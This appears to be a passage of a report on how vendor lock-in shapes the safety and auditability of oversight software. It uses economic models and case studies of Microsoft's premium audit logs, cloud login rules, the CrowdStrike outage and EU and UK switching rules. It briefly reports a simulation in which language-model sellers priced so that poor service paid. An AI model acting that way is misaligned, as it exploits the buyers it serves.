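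In Tsoy's model, the provider sets its level of safety before negotiating, and the firms know what that level is worth to them. Calder usually doesn't know what a vendor's level of safety is worth. The fees in the model also reflect only losses that the firms bear, so they give the provider no reason to protect employees whose salaries an agent might leak, unless the leak costs the employer money. The model also leaves out catastrophic risks.

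### If the vendor had a name to lose

Burnat and Davidson leave the effect of reputation for later work. They think repeated dealings might discipline the vendor or might make symbolic compliance permanent.

Reputation can close much of the gap. A simple way to include it in the worked example is to add the future profit the vendor would lose, as in the quality-bond argument, to the regulator's penalty. If a proven failure cost the vendor as much in lost business as in penalties, *λF* would double from 1 to 2. At high lock-in, mitigation would then rise from 0.23 to 0.41, and harm would fall by almost half, to 0.19.

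The threat of losing customers does less to make the vendor open. Customers learn of failures from the same evidence as the regulator, so a vendor with more to lose also has more reason to keep that evidence scarce. The extra revenue needed to move the vendor past the floor stays at about 0.50 in this version. If captive customers stay after a failure, the lost business will also be worth much less than the penalty.

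The model probably also exaggerates the effect of lock-in by assuming that monitoring only helps the deployer recover money after harm, and never prevents it. Calder also monitors payments to stop bad ones before they settle, and it has reason to do so whether or not it can leave its vendor. Raising *s* from 1 to 9 cuts effective recourse from 0.5 to 0.1, so at a given risk, monitoring becomes 80 percent less valuable. If timely monitoring also saved half of the loss directly, its value would fall from 1.0 to 0.6, or 40 percent. A locked-in customer that can see clearly what its agents do may therefore monitor them more closely than the model predicts.

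The direction of the main result still holds under these changes, provided that recourse depends at least partly on being able to leave. But if buyers reward openness strongly enough, the vendor no longer stops exactly at the floor. Burnat and Davidson suggest testing the rest by checking whether monitoring and repairs increase after real events, such as the introduction of rules that make it easier to move between providers. Differences in risk between industries could easily distort such a comparison.

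### Effort moves to what the buyer measures

So far, auditability has meant real evidence. But a purchasing form may reward something that only resembles such evidence, such as a policy document or a dashboard that nobody can search. Setting *α* to zero in the worked example represents this case. Harm at high lock-in then rises from 0.37 to 0.51, and raising the floor does not reduce it.

In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) explain why rewarding the visible part of a job can make the rest worse. Their opening example is a proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill the skills on the test and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing. Pay affects how people divide their attention among tasks as well as how hard they work.

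The size of the right reward depends on what it displaces. Leaving aside the cost of risk, the best payment for one unit of measured work is

*B*₁ − *B*₂ × *d*

*B*₁ is the value of a unit of measured work, *B*₂ is the value of a unit of unmeasured work, and *d* is how much unmeasured work each measured unit displaces. Holmstrom and Milgrom derive *d* from the worker's costs. Suppose another item on a vendor's feature list is worth $10,000 to its customers, and the engineers who build it give up eight days of filter maintenance worth $1,500 a day. The result is $10,000 − $12,000, or −$2,000, so customers would do better to discourage the item than to reward it.

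They also prove a starker result about a building contractor. The homeowner can measure whether the work finishes on time but not how much care the contractor takes, and a job done with no care is worthless. The contractor is willing to do a certain amount of work for a flat fee and will divide it as the homeowner asks. Any bonus for punctuality leads the contractor to put all that effort into finishing on time. The best contract therefore pays a flat fee, even if the contractor does not mind risk.

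The diagnosis fits oversight software better than the remedy. The flat fee works because the contractor takes some pleasure in the job and will do part of it carefully without extra pay. A vendor that answers to shareholders may treat a flat fee as permission to cut maintenance. Calder may get more use from their finding that employers should give easily measured tasks to one worker and hard-to-measure tasks to another. It could, for instance, have one company keep the logs and another maintain the filters, so that the same engineers would not have to split their time between paperwork and maintenance.

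Burnat and Davidson's model gives auditability and mitigation separate costs, so it leaves out competition for staff. If both need the same security staff, raising the minimum level of auditability encourages mitigation by producing more evidence, but it also takes away some of the people who would do the mitigating.

### Buyers who cannot judge what they bought

The deployer in the model sees how much mitigation the vendor has done, although it ignores this when deciding whether to buy. Real buyers often can't see it at all. If the deployer has to guess, the vendor can no longer reduce monitoring by making the product safer, because the deployer doesn't notice the improvement. Under this assumption, harm in the worked example rises from 0.37 to 0.39 at high lock-in and from 0.27 to 0.33 at lower lock-in. Hidden quality therefore cuts the benefit of easier switching by about a third, from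 a 0.10 reduction in harm to about 0.07.

Akerlof (1970) showed in *The Market for "Lemons"* that hidden quality can destroy a market. In the used-car market, for example, owners know how good their cars are, but buyers don't. Suppose the cars' values to their owners are spread evenly from $0 to $2,000, and each car is worth 50% more to a buyer. At a price of $1,000, only owners of cars worth $1,000 or less will sell. The average car on offer is then worth $500 to its owner and $750 to a buyer, so nobody will pay $1,000. The same is true at any other price, so no cars are sold, even though every possible sale would benefit both sides.

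Applied to oversight, the argument is that if customers can't tell an expensive, well-maintained filter from a neglected one, the vendor with the better filter can't charge more for it. That vendor then cuts its spending or leaves the market. Akerlof lists several remedies, including guarantees and brand names. But a brand protects buyers only if they can buy less of it after a disappointment, and Calder's switching cost makes that hard.

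Security buyers have described something similar. Debate Security's *Cybersecurity Technology Efficacy* (2020) drew on more than 100 interviews, about half of them with heads of security. Ninety percent of those interviewed thought security products did not work as well as they needed to, and none referred to a common definition of working well. One head of security described buying a product and then having to "cross our fingers and hope the technology will work". The study collected opinions and did not test products, and a security vendor, Garrison Technology, paid for its author's time.

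Unlike the used-car market in the example, the security market did not collapse. Spending had risen by 58 percent in five years. One likely reason is that buyers, as Debate Security found, were partly trying to do enough to comply. A weak filter that satisfies an auditor is still worth paying for, so vendors can keep selling low-quality products.

In economics, credence goods are products and services whose buyers depend on the seller to know what they need, and may be unable to tell even afterwards what they received. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) gives car repairs, medical treatment and software as examples. Oversight is hard to judge even among credence goods, because in a month without attacks, a strong filter and a neglected one give Calder the same result.

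They tested several remedies in an experiment with 936 people, who traded as buyers and sellers for 16 rounds. Each buyer needed either high or low quality without knowing which, and the seller found out before choosing what to supply. With no safeguards, sellers gave inadequate quality in 53 percent of the cases that called for high quality. The figure was 56 percent when buyers could recognise sellers they had dealt with before, 73 percent when they could choose among competing sellers, and 64 percent when they could do both. The differences were not statistically significant, but they offer no sign that reputation or competition helped. Buyers knew only about their own dealings, much as Calder knows little about how its vendor treats other customers.

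In the basic version, which had no safeguards, 27 percent of sellers supplied the right quality in every round even though quality was hidden. Requiring adequate quality had the largest effect, raising the share of possible gains that people achieved from 18 to 84 percent.

Reputation did better when buyers could check afterwards which quality they had received. Inadequate quality then fell from 60 percent in the basic version to 36 percent when buyers could both recognise and choose their sellers. This is some support for giving customers the full log and an affordable way to leave. But checking alone may not be enough. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025) ran simulations where language models played both buyers and sellers, and no buyer approached a seller even though buyers could verify what they got. Most of the sellers set prices that made poor service more profitable.

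Simple labels can also help. In *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) had people complete tasks such as spotting fake hotel reviews, either alone or by delegating to one of ten AI systems, some of them poor. Some participants saw each system's accuracy but not the quality of its data, which determined how well it would handle new cases. This partial label helped them avoid bad systems, and the improvement offset a doubling in the number of bad systems. It helped less when bad systems made up most of the pool.

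Even when participants saw both scores, they delegated only about 58 percent of decisions to systems that were right 90 percent of the time, and lost around a fifth of what full delegation would have earned. The labels in the experiment were accurate, and the AI systems did not change in response to them. But a vendor that knows which score buyers will see can spend its money raising that score and let the hidden one fall.

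## What happened when Microsoft sold security monitoring as a premium product?

For years, Microsoft sold its best security monitoring only with its most expensive licence. Two attacks on the US government, one discovered in late 2020 and the other in June 2023, show what that monitoring could do and what happened to customers that had not bought it. The main product in this case is an audit log, the kind of feature Calder would use to trace a fake invoice. Many of the customers would have found it hard to leave Microsoft.

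### A licence that cost nearly 60 percent more

The first attack is known as SolarWinds, after a software company whose updates Russian hackers had tampered with. The hackers stole sensitive documents from several federal agencies, including the one responsible for the country's nuclear weapons. ProPublica, a non-profit news organisation, reported in 2024 that the hackers had exploited a flaw in a Microsoft product, and that one of the company's engineers had warned about the flaw for years.

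If ProPublica's account is right, competition rather than lock-in made this product less safe, because Microsoft left the flaw open for fear of annoying customers who could still choose a rival. The engineer's fix would have slowed people down when they logged on. ProPublica reports that the managers responsible would not accept that while they were competing fiercely with other sellers of sign-in tools, and that they also worried about losing a very large federal cloud contract. Microsoft says it reviewed the problem several times and weighed the disruption to customers, the ease of an attack and the other protections available.

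Congress took an interest in Microsoft's pricing. Many federal employees then had a G3 licence, which covered Windows, Word, Outlook and similar products. The G5 licence added advanced security tools, at a retail price nearly 60 percent higher. Without those tools, an agency was less likely to notice an intrusion and had less evidence to investigate afterwards. At a hearing in February 2021, Representative Jim Langevin asked Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, whether the added security was a profit centre. Smith replied that Microsoft was a for-profit company and that, charity aside, "everything that we do is designed to generate a return".

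Private companies choose between similar licences, called E3 and E5. *Microsoft must stop selling security as a premium offering* (Foley, 2024) put the price of E5 at $57 per user per month. If E5 also costs 60 percent more than E3, upgrading Calder's 400 office staff would cost about $100,000 a year, roughly the amount of two fake invoices. Buying the parts separately would not save Calder much. Microsoft sold the security and compliance tools as two add-ons at $12 each, but after price rises in 2022, E3 with both add-ons cost more than E5. Upgrading only the accounts team would be risky, since most of the tools switch on for the whole organisation and rarely check which users are licensed.

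Soon after the hearing, Microsoft offered federal customers a free one-year trial of Advanced Audit, its tool for detecting and investigating attacks. Steve Faehl, who leads security for Microsoft's federal business, told ProPublica that the company was surprised by how few agencies took it up, and that it had learned a lesson. Karan Sondhi, a former Microsoft salesperson, said customers may not use free software because somebody still has to install it and retrain the staff. An agency that might lose the tool after a year had little reason to take on that work.

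### Free software, with consultants to install it

In May 2021 President Biden ordered federal agencies to strengthen their cyber defences. The administration believed Microsoft should include its advanced security tools in the licences the government already had, with the safest settings on by default. An executive told ProPublica that Microsoft would not consider giving the tools away permanently. Microsoft instead offered agencies the G5 security tools free for up to a year. At a White House summit that August, its chief executive, Satya Nadella, also pledged $150 million of technical services, with consultants to install the products and train people to use them. Microsoft staff called this the White House Offer.

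Eight former Microsoft employees who had worked on the free G5 offer described to ProPublica a plan to turn free users into paying ones. Sales staff had pushed the G5 for years with little success, because agencies balked at the price and already used other vendors' products for some of the same jobs. Consultants would work the upgrade into agency employees' daily routines to make it what salespeople called "sticky". Three people said that a vice-president, Wes Anderson, had asked for forecasts of which customers would pay for the G5 once the free period ended. Staff also expected the upgrades to increase the use of Azure, Microsoft's metered cloud service. They advised agencies to save money by dropping rival security products that the G5 made redundant.

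Former sales staff said every Defense Department customer that accepted the offer, including all the military branches, began paying for the G5 when its agreement came up for renewal in 2022 or 2023.

Most of these witnesses spoke anonymously, and Sondhi now works for Trellix, a competitor that says it lost federal business after the offer. Microsoft did not deny the forecasts and called forecasting a normal part of business. It told ProPublica that its only goal was to answer an urgent government request, that agencies were free to use other vendors, and that it had no guarantee anyone would renew. Faehl said customers kept the upgrades because they performed well. Much of this is compatible with the salespeople's account, since a company can meet a real request in the way that earns it the most money.

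The security benefit was probably real as well, though nobody has measured it. The Defense Department said it had tested products from several vendors, which it declined to name, and that the upgrade was crucial to its security goals. Given the weak response to the first trial, it seems unlikely that many agencies would have got the new tools running without the consultants.

The installation that made the tools useful also made them expensive to replace. Suppose, with invented figures, that the G5 costs an agency $60 per user per year more than the G3, while a rival sells equally good tools for $40. Installing either product costs $80 per user. If the agency had to pay for installation itself, three years of Microsoft's tools would cost $260 per user and three years of the rival's $200, so it would choose the rival. If Microsoft has already installed its own product for free, then at the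 end of the trial three years of Microsoft's tools cost $180 and three years of the rival's still cost $200, so the agency stays. The free consulting corresponds to the low first price in Farrell and Klemperer's model.

In this example, the agency pays $20 less than if it had chosen the rival from the start and also gets a free year. At later renewals, however, Microsoft can raise its price, and the agency would still have to pay $80 to leave. Several government contracting specialists told ProPublica that the deals sidestepped open-bidding rules or might have broken them. Microsoft says it complied with the law. In June 2024 the company offered rural hospitals a similar deal, with the private-sector equivalent of the G5 free for one year.

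### How the State Department noticed an intrusion

In May and June 2023, hackers whom US investigators linked to the Chinese government read email stored in Microsoft's cloud. The group, which Microsoft calls Storm-0558, had obtained a Microsoft signing key and used it to forge sign-in credentials that the company's systems accepted. The hackers got into the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary and the ambassador to China. They downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The fullest account is the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of government officials and private experts.

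The State Department was the first victim to notice. It had bought the G5 licence, which included MailItemsAccessed, a log of access to mailboxes. Its security team had used the log to write custom alerts, including one nicknamed Big Yellow Taxi. On June 15 the team saw something odd, and the next day Big Yellow Taxi went off several times. The activity could have been innocent, and the alert had raised false alarms before, but the team investigated and contacted Microsoft.

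The log was a working control because it helped people catch the intruders sooner. State told the FBI that the hackers had been in its mailboxes since June 13, two days before the team noticed. The Commerce Department did not have the log and learned of its breach only when Microsoft told it on June 23. Records later showed that the hackers had first gained access on June 6, 17 days earlier. Microsoft was looking for victims only because State had called. This compares just two departments, and State's dates came from early in the investigation. But CISA, the US government's cyber defence agency, recreated part of the attack and concluded that the hackers could not have avoided leaving traces in the log.

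The log did not block anything. Microsoft cancelled the stolen key on June 24, nine days after State first saw signs of trouble. The Cyber Safety Review Board points out that buying the licence would not have been enough either. Few organisations studied this very large log in detail, and smaller ones would struggle to. State's alerts drew on three years of dealing with unusual access to mailboxes. If Calder had bought the same licence and nobody had written a rule, the log would have helped it find out what the hackers had read, but it probably would not have detected them.

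Microsoft did not detect the theft or use of its own key. The company had stopped replacing keys of this type in 2021 after an outage, and had no alert for old keys that were still active. Other large cloud providers had protections that Microsoft lacked. Microsoft also lacked the records to work out how the hackers had obtained the key. In September 2023 it published a likely explanation, soon realised it had no evidence for it, and did not correct the statement until March 2024.

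The Cyber Safety Review Board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. Joyce (2024), a member of the panel, also reported in *Cyber Safety Review Board* seeing significant effort by the company to clear up old systems and improve its security. The board advised Microsoft's leaders to consider prioritizing security work over new cloud features until security had substantially improved, so that the two would not compete for resources. This recommendation bears on Holmstrom and Milgrom's argument about divided attention. A company can sell a premium monitoring tool as a feature, but few customers would have noticed the replacement of an old key.

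### Victims who could not look back

Few, if any, of the other victims had bought the enhanced log. If the State Department was the only one that had, the log covered one organisation in 22, or less than 5 percent.

After the attack, Commerce and other victims depended on Microsoft to learn how much harm its own failure had done them. Microsoft switched the log on for victims without the premium licence, but it could not give them earlier records because it had never collected them. Commerce asked for the internal logs that had given Microsoft some of its information, but received only portions, which limited the department's own assessment. British victims also lacked the enhanced log, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre could not fully check what Microsoft told it about earlier activity.

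Commerce still lacked the licence almost two years after the White House summit, so the offer had not reached every department. State's discovery is not evidence that the offer worked, since ProPublica does not name State among the agencies that accepted it.

State's spending helped the other 21 organisations, which paid nothing towards it. An invented example shows why this matters for the price. Suppose an attack hits 22 organisations, and each one that has the log and studies it has a 20 percent chance of noticing within a month, independently of the others. If only one does so, the chance that anybody notices is 20 percent. If all 22 have the log but only five study it, the chance is

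1 − 0.8⁵ = 0.67

or 67 percent. One organisation's alert can lead to protection for everybody, but each buyer compares the price only with its own benefit. Too few will buy the log even if each decides sensibly for itself. Catalini and colleagues' case for treating incident records as public goods rests on a similar benefit to others.

The premium tier may still have done some good, because storing logs for every customer costs money and Microsoft might have built less detailed ones if nobody had paid extra. Unlike the vendor in Burnat and Davidson's model, Microsoft offered more evidence than the minimum to customers who would pay for it. It is impossible to tell from this case whether Microsoft would have developed the same log without the higher price. By 2023, though, the log existed, and the remaining question was who should have access to it.

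### What became free

Microsoft disclosed the intrusion on July 11, 2023, and eight days later promised wider access to its logs. *Microsoft to broaden access to cloud security logs following China e-mail hack* (Foley, 2023) reported that standard-tier customers would get detailed records of email access and more than 30 other types of log data. CISA announced that the change would begin in September, at no extra charge, for federal and commercial customers.

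| Date | Change | Who benefited | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Microsoft promised the additional logs at no extra charge | Federal and commercial customers, from September | CISA |
| October 2023 | Microsoft raised default storage from 90 to 180 days | Customers on the standard audit tier | Foley |
| February 2024 | Microsoft began providing the logs and switching them on automatically | All federal civilian agencies, on any licence | CISA |
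| 2025 | CISA published a guide to switching on and using the logs | Public and private organisations, especially those with E3 or G3 licences and above | CISA |

Delivery took longer than the first announcement suggested. In February 2024, SC Media reported that Microsoft had put federal agencies first and that the worldwide rollout would "take time", partly because the company wanted to watch the load on its systems. The 2025 guide addressed the problem that the State Department had solved on its own. It explained what each new log recorded, how administrators could turn it on, and how to search it for signs of common attacks.

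Several features stayed in the premium tiers. According to Foley, in April 2024 customers still needed the premium audit product to keep logs for a year, and another add-on to keep them for up to ten years. Under the 2023 plan, premium customers also kept better ways to search the logs and move them automatically into other analysis tools. Wes Miller, an analyst at Foley's firm, Directions on Microsoft, complained that Microsoft's top security services "keep moving to higher and higher shelves". Microsoft now includes its agent console in a $99 bundle, a tier above E5.

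Storage time matters because hackers can stay hidden for longer than logs are kept. In September 2023, Microsoft told customers to check their records from April 2021 to June 2023 for signs of the same group. Miller noted in an update to Foley's earlier article that by then, E3 customers could see nothing from before June 2023, and E5 customers nothing from before September 2022, unless they had stored copies elsewhere. With the new 180-day limit, E3 customers' logs would have gone back only to about March 2023.

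In March 2024, the Cyber Safety Review Board said cloud providers should stop selling detailed logging as part of a paid package. It wanted them to agree on a minimum standard under which they would log every access to a customer's business data, give the customer the logs at no additional charge, and keep them for at least six months. Microsoft's 180-day retention period roughly matches the last requirement. The board also wanted the logs to show when the provider itself had opened the data. This would have been the more unusual gain for a customer like Commerce, because the logs would provide evidence about the vendor's conduct as well as an intruder's.

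### Who made Microsoft change its mind?

Customers did not get the free logs by leaving Microsoft. Eight days is far too short for a government department to move its email, and the Defense Department had just signed up for the more expensive licence. In May 2024, Senators Ron Wyden and Eric Schmitt were still criticising the department for increasing its dependence on Microsoft.

The pressure came from public officials. CISA had spent several years identifying logs that were critical for detecting attacks but cost extra, and had worked with Microsoft on the problem for a year before the announcement. The intrusion then made the argument against charging extra for these logs easy to explain, because most victims had not bought the log that exposed the hackers. Wyden later compared Microsoft to "an arsonist selling firefighting services", but nothing in the review board's findings suggests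 that Microsoft left its systems weak in order to sell monitoring.

The threat of losing government business may have helped. After SolarWinds, Wyden had called on the government to reconsider its dependence on Microsoft before awarding it more contracts, and a company with so much federal business would have noticed. But the government had also complained loudly in 2021, and Microsoft responded then with a temporary trial, followed by an offer that ended in higher sales. Microsoft gave up part of the premium permanently only after another serious failure, when the victim could show exactly which paid feature had made the difference.

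This is close to what Hirschman meant by voice, but the complaints came from senators and a national security agency. If Calder had asked Microsoft for the same log in 2022, it would probably have received a price quote for E5. Calder still benefited from these complaints, because the change also covered commercial customers.

### The surcharge for single sign-on

Many software vendors have priced another security feature, single sign-on (SSO), in a similar way. SSO lets employees reach all their applications through one company account, and vendors often include it only in their more expensive business plans. Critics call the price difference the "SSO tax".

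Suppose Calder uses a warehouse application that costs $10 per user per month, or $25 with single sign-on. For 60 warehouse staff, the difference is $10,800 a year, so Calder keeps the cheaper plan and gives everyone a separate password. When a supervisor leaves, an administrator closes the company account but forgets the warehouse one. The former supervisor can still log in and change delivery addresses. Calder's sign-in system can't prevent this, even if it works perfectly, because it doesn't cover applications whose vendors charge too much to connect to it.

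Vendors can defend the surcharge for single sign-on by arguing that large companies value the feature most and can best afford it, which lets small customers pay less for the basic product. That argument is weakest when a small company needs the feature for safety rather than convenience. Cost also justifies this surcharge less well than it justifies charging for logs, because logs take up more storage every month, whereas most of the work of supporting single sign-on comes when the vendor first builds it.

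### When rivals object to free security

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) opened a competition inquiry into Microsoft in late 2024. Fortune (2024) reported that part of it concerned Entra ID, the Microsoft product that checks users' identities when they log in to cloud software. Competitors had complained that Microsoft's licence terms and bundles made it harder for other security companies to compete. A person familiar with the inquiry told ProPublica that the FTC considered it a sign of excessive market power that Microsoft had won more federal business even as it left the government vulnerable to hackers.

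The inquiry survived the change of administration, Fortune (2025) reported that March. In February 2026, the FTC sent formal demands for information to at least half a dozen of Microsoft's competitors, according to Bloomberg's *FTC Ratchets Up Microsoft Probe, Queries Rivals on Cloud, AI* (2026). Some of the questions concerned how Microsoft includes AI, security and identity software in other products such as Windows and Office. The FTC was still investigating in June, according to a Network World article reposted on longform.social. In Britain, the CMA proposed in October 2026 to give Microsoft's business software "strategic market status", according to Reuters' *UK competition regulator targets Microsoft’s business software grip* (2026). The proposal is not final, but it could lead to rules on bundling.

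These inquiries are in tension with the review board's advice. The board wanted Microsoft to include security logging in the basic product, but rivals object that they cannot sell security tools to customers who already get Microsoft's in a bundle. If a regulator banned bundling outright, Microsoft might charge separately for logging again, while encouraging Microsoft to include everything could leave customers with a single supplier for both their email system and the tools that monitor it.

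It would help if customers received the complete log for free, in a format any product could read, and Microsoft had to compete with companies such as Trellix to find the attacks in it. The Cyber Safety Review Board's view allowed for this competition, since it expected many customers to need additional or third-party tools even after logging became free. Microsoft's 2023 plan gave standard customers much more of the log, but automatic transfer into other analysis tools, which would have made it easier to use a rival's product, remained a premium feature.

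## Have cloud providers used their hold on customers to make them safer?

Microsoft charged customers extra for the log that exposed the 2023 intruders. The following year, it announced that everyone who manages services in Azure, its cloud, would soon need more than a password to sign in. Amazon and the data company Snowflake have also imposed safeguards that many customers had left off. These cases are the best support for the idea that a vendor can annoy customers for their own good when they can't easily leave. How strongly they support it depends on how hard it was for those customers to leave, and on whether lock-in played any part in the vendors' decisions.

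### How hard is it to leave a cloud provider?

The CMA found in its 2025 decision that fewer than 1 percent of cloud customers switch provider in a year. If 1 percent switched each year and none left for other reasons, the average customer would stay for 100 years. Microsoft and Amazon Web Services (AWS) each had between 30 and 40 percent of sales of rented computing power and storage across the UK and the European Economic Area in 2024. Google, in third place, had 5 to 10 percent. Microsoft and AWS had both earned returns well above their cost of capital for years, which is the kind of profit that Klein and Leffler's argument requires.

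Customers told the CMA that they valued the providers' quality and innovation. But the CMA also found barriers that lock customers into their first choice of provider. Providers' services work differently, so a program written for one cloud may need rewriting for another. Discounts for customers who commit to spending a set amount did not, in their current form, harm competition.

Providers also charge egress fees for moving data out. Actual bills don't show the full effect of these fees, because a customer who stays to avoid them pays nothing. The CMA's *Appendix M* therefore multiplied the amount of data that UK customers stored by the list price of moving it out once. Spread over a typical three-year contract, the average fee came to between 0 and 5 percent of a customer's yearly cloud spending, and the smallest customers faced the highest percentages. AWS and Microsoft objected that many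 customers get discounts, which would make the estimate too high. It could also be too low, because a customer may have to move some data more than once during a long switch.

Suppose Calder pays $60,000 a year for a cloud that holds 20 terabytes of its records, and the egress fee is 9 cents per gigabyte. Moving all the records out would cost about $1,800, or 3 percent of one year's bill. Calder would probably spend far more rewriting the programs that use those records.

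Microsoft's software licences add another barrier. The CMA found that Microsoft can charge AWS and Google more for products such as Windows Server than it charges some of its own cloud customers. A company that depends on those products therefore has a reason to choose Azure, even if it prefers a rival's cloud. The CMA did not estimate the actual overcharge, but it calculated that prices 5 percent above those in a well-functioning market would cost UK customers about £500 million a year.

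### Safeguards that customers had not chosen

Multi-factor login requires a second proof of identity, such as a code on a phone, so a stolen password alone isn't enough to get in. Most customers had the option for years without using it. In early 2020, Microsoft said only 11 percent of its business accounts used it. By then, Microsoft had begun turning on basic protections, including multi-factor login, for new customers, who could switch them off.

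Microsoft announced the compulsory version in May 2024 and began enforcing it that October for people who sign in to Azure's main administration pages. A year later it extended the rule to command-line tools and other routes. Customers could ask for more time but could not opt out permanently. Four months before the announcement, Microsoft had disclosed that Russian hackers had reached its corporate email by guessing the password of an old test account that had no second login step.

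The evidence that multi-factor login works is strong, although much of it comes from the companies that require it. In *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?* (2023), Meyer and colleagues at Microsoft examined a large set of business accounts with suspicious activity. They estimated that multi-factor login cut the risk of a takeover by 99.22 percent, and by 98.56 percent when the password had already leaked. The study was observational, and customers who turn on multi-factor login may also be more careful in other ways.

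Google's experience comes closer to testing what happens when a provider imposes the control. In 2021 it turned on a second sign-in step for more than 150 million people without being asked, and it later reported that account takeovers among them had fallen by half. Google published no comparison group, and these were mostly personal accounts. Still, a 50 percent reduction may be a better guide than 99 percent to how well the control works for people who never chose it.

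Snowflake tightened its login rules after criminals stole data from its customers. Between April and June 2024, the criminals logged in to customers' accounts with passwords that malware had stolen, in some cases years earlier. Those accounts had no second login step. Snowflake and the security firm Mandiant notified about 165 organisations that they might be affected. The criminals stole call and text records covering nearly all of AT&T's mobile customers. In July Snowflake gave administrators a way to require a second login step, and in October it made this the default for people using passwords in new accounts. Existing customers had more time. In December the company said it would block password-only logins by November 2025.

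Amazon's storage service, S3, keeps files in containers called buckets. New buckets were always private, but customers often opened them to the internet by mistake. In June 2017, a researcher found personal details of 198 million American voters in a bucket that anyone could read. Amazon introduced a setting that overrides such mistakes in November 2018 and made it the default for new buckets in April 2023, almost six years after the voter leak.

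Datadog, which sells monitoring software, reported in *State of Cloud Security 2024* that the setting covered 79 percent of its customers' buckets, up from 73 percent a year earlier, but that the share open to the public had stayed at about 1.5 percent. Some of the public buckets were probably open on purpose, since companies use them to publish images and web pages. Others may have been older than the new default, which did not change existing buckets. The figures cover only one vendor's customers and can't isolate the effect of Amazon's decision.

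### Did lock-in make the difference?

Compulsory safeguards annoy customers because scripts stop working and staff who forget their phones can't log in, so some customers consider leaving. Suppose a new login rule makes 5 percent of a provider's customers want to go. The provider loses 0.5 percent of its customers if one in ten of those are able to move, and 2.5 percent if half are. Lock-in therefore means a provider loses fewer customers when it imposes such a rule.

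Lock-in explains much less about when providers acted. Amazon's customers could not easily leave in 2018, yet the company waited until 2023 to change the default. Snowflake's customers had built their data systems around its product before the data thefts. Other large providers, which also had captive customers, already had protections against stolen signing keys that Microsoft lacked in 2023.

Public pressure explains the providers' stricter login rules at least as well as lock-in does. In May 2024, CISA launched a voluntary pledge to design safer software, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft were among the first 68 signatories. One of the pledge's goals was wider use of multi-factor login. Google Cloud announced later that year that it would make multi-factor login mandatory, and AWS required it for its most powerful accounts. When all the large providers tighten their rules at about the same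 time, customers who dislike the change can't move to a similar-sized provider with looser rules, even if switching is cheap.

Providers with a hold on their customers may also favour safeguards that burden the customer over those the provider must pay for. Requiring multi-factor login costs a provider little and mostly inconveniences customers, whereas detailed logs are a continuing expense for the provider.

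### A faulty update that reached everyone

A vendor that can protect all its customers at once can also harm them all with a single mistake. CrowdStrike sells security software that runs deep inside Windows and watches for attacks. On July 19, 2024, it sent its customers a faulty data file that crashed their computers. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but many computers could not restart until someone repaired them by hand.

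Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million Windows computers crashed, less than 1 percent of all Windows machines. They included computers at airlines, hospitals and banks, so the effects were far larger than that percentage suggests. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights. Parametrix, which insures companies against cloud outages, used a model rather than company accounts to estimate that the 500 largest US companies, excluding Microsoft, had direct losses of $5.4 billion.

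Some customers had chosen to run an older version of the software in case a new one was faulty, but this did not help because the setting did not cover data files of this kind. CrowdStrike later began releasing such files in stages and gave customers more say over when they receive them. If it had first sent the file to 1 percent of the affected machines and waited two hours, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. However, waiting also delays protection, because the software uses these files to recognise new attacks.

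The number of vendors matters even if the largest one is the most careful. Suppose 10,000 companies all use one vendor, which has a 0.5 percent chance each year of sending out a disastrous update. On average, 50 companies a year are hit. If the companies were split equally among ten independent vendors, each twice as likely to send one out, the average would rise to 100. But there would be almost no chance of all 10,000 failing on the same day, which has a 1 in 200 chance of happening each year with a single vendor. Simultaneous failures are more dangerous because a hospital whose computers are down can send patients elsewhere only if other hospitals nearby are still working.

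Few customers left CrowdStrike afterwards. For the quarter that ended in October 2024, the company reported retaining 97 percent of its subscription revenue, a fall of less than half a percentage point. Long contracts may have delayed some departures, and CrowdStrike offered customers extra products and flexible terms. Many may have thought the software was still the best available. Still, the fact that few customers left soon after a failure everybody noticed weakens the argument that fear of losing customers keeps a vendor careful. CrowdStrike changed its procedures anyway, perhaps because it feared losing new customers, or because of lawsuits and the publicity.

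### New rights to leave

The EU's Data Act is meant to make it easier for customers to leave cloud providers of any size. A provider can require at most two months' notice and must then normally complete the move within 30 days, or within seven months if 30 days is technically unfeasible.

| Date | Step | Effect on customers |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | The Data Act's switching rules take effect | EU customers gain a right to leave and take their data |
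| March 2026 | AWS and Microsoft announce voluntary changes in the UK | Customers who switch get 180 days to move data out free |
| December 2026 | The European Commission designates AWS and Azure as gatekeepers | Both companies have six months to comply with extra rules |
| January 2027 | The Data Act bans switching charges | EU customers no longer pay the old provider to move |
| February 2027 | The CMA must decide on Microsoft's business software | Designation would allow binding rules, including on licensing |

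Until January 2027, providers may charge EU customers no more than their own costs for the switch, and after that they may charge nothing for switching. IBM planned to follow this timetable, according to the CMA's *Appendix N Egress fees free switching programmes*. The ban on switching charges does not cover penalties for ending a contract early.

Free data transfer would do little to reduce Calder's $90,000 bill for leaving its oversight vendor, because the bill included no egress fee. Other parts of the Data Act could help more. Under its preamble, customers may take their settings for security and access rights with them. Calder could then export its 140 approval rules, but a rule written for one console may not work in another, so somebody would still have to translate and test it. The obligation to provide usable exports might save more of the $20,000 for keeping the old log readable.

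In Britain, the inquiry group behind the 2025 decision recommended that the CMA consider giving AWS and Microsoft "strategic market status" in cloud services, which would allow binding rules. The CMA's board chose instead to accept voluntary steps from both companies and investigate Microsoft's business software (*Actions on cloud and business software*, 2026). The choice prompted debate over whether the regulator was doing enough, according to Tech Policy Press' *UK cloud regulator opts for voluntary commitments, launches Microsoft investigation*.

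The voluntary steps are substantive. Microsoft and AWS gave departing customers 180 days to move their data out free, up from 60 at Microsoft and 90 at AWS, and included customers who move only a single service. They also promised to charge no more than cost for transfers between clouds when a customer uses both, and to write these rights into UK contracts.

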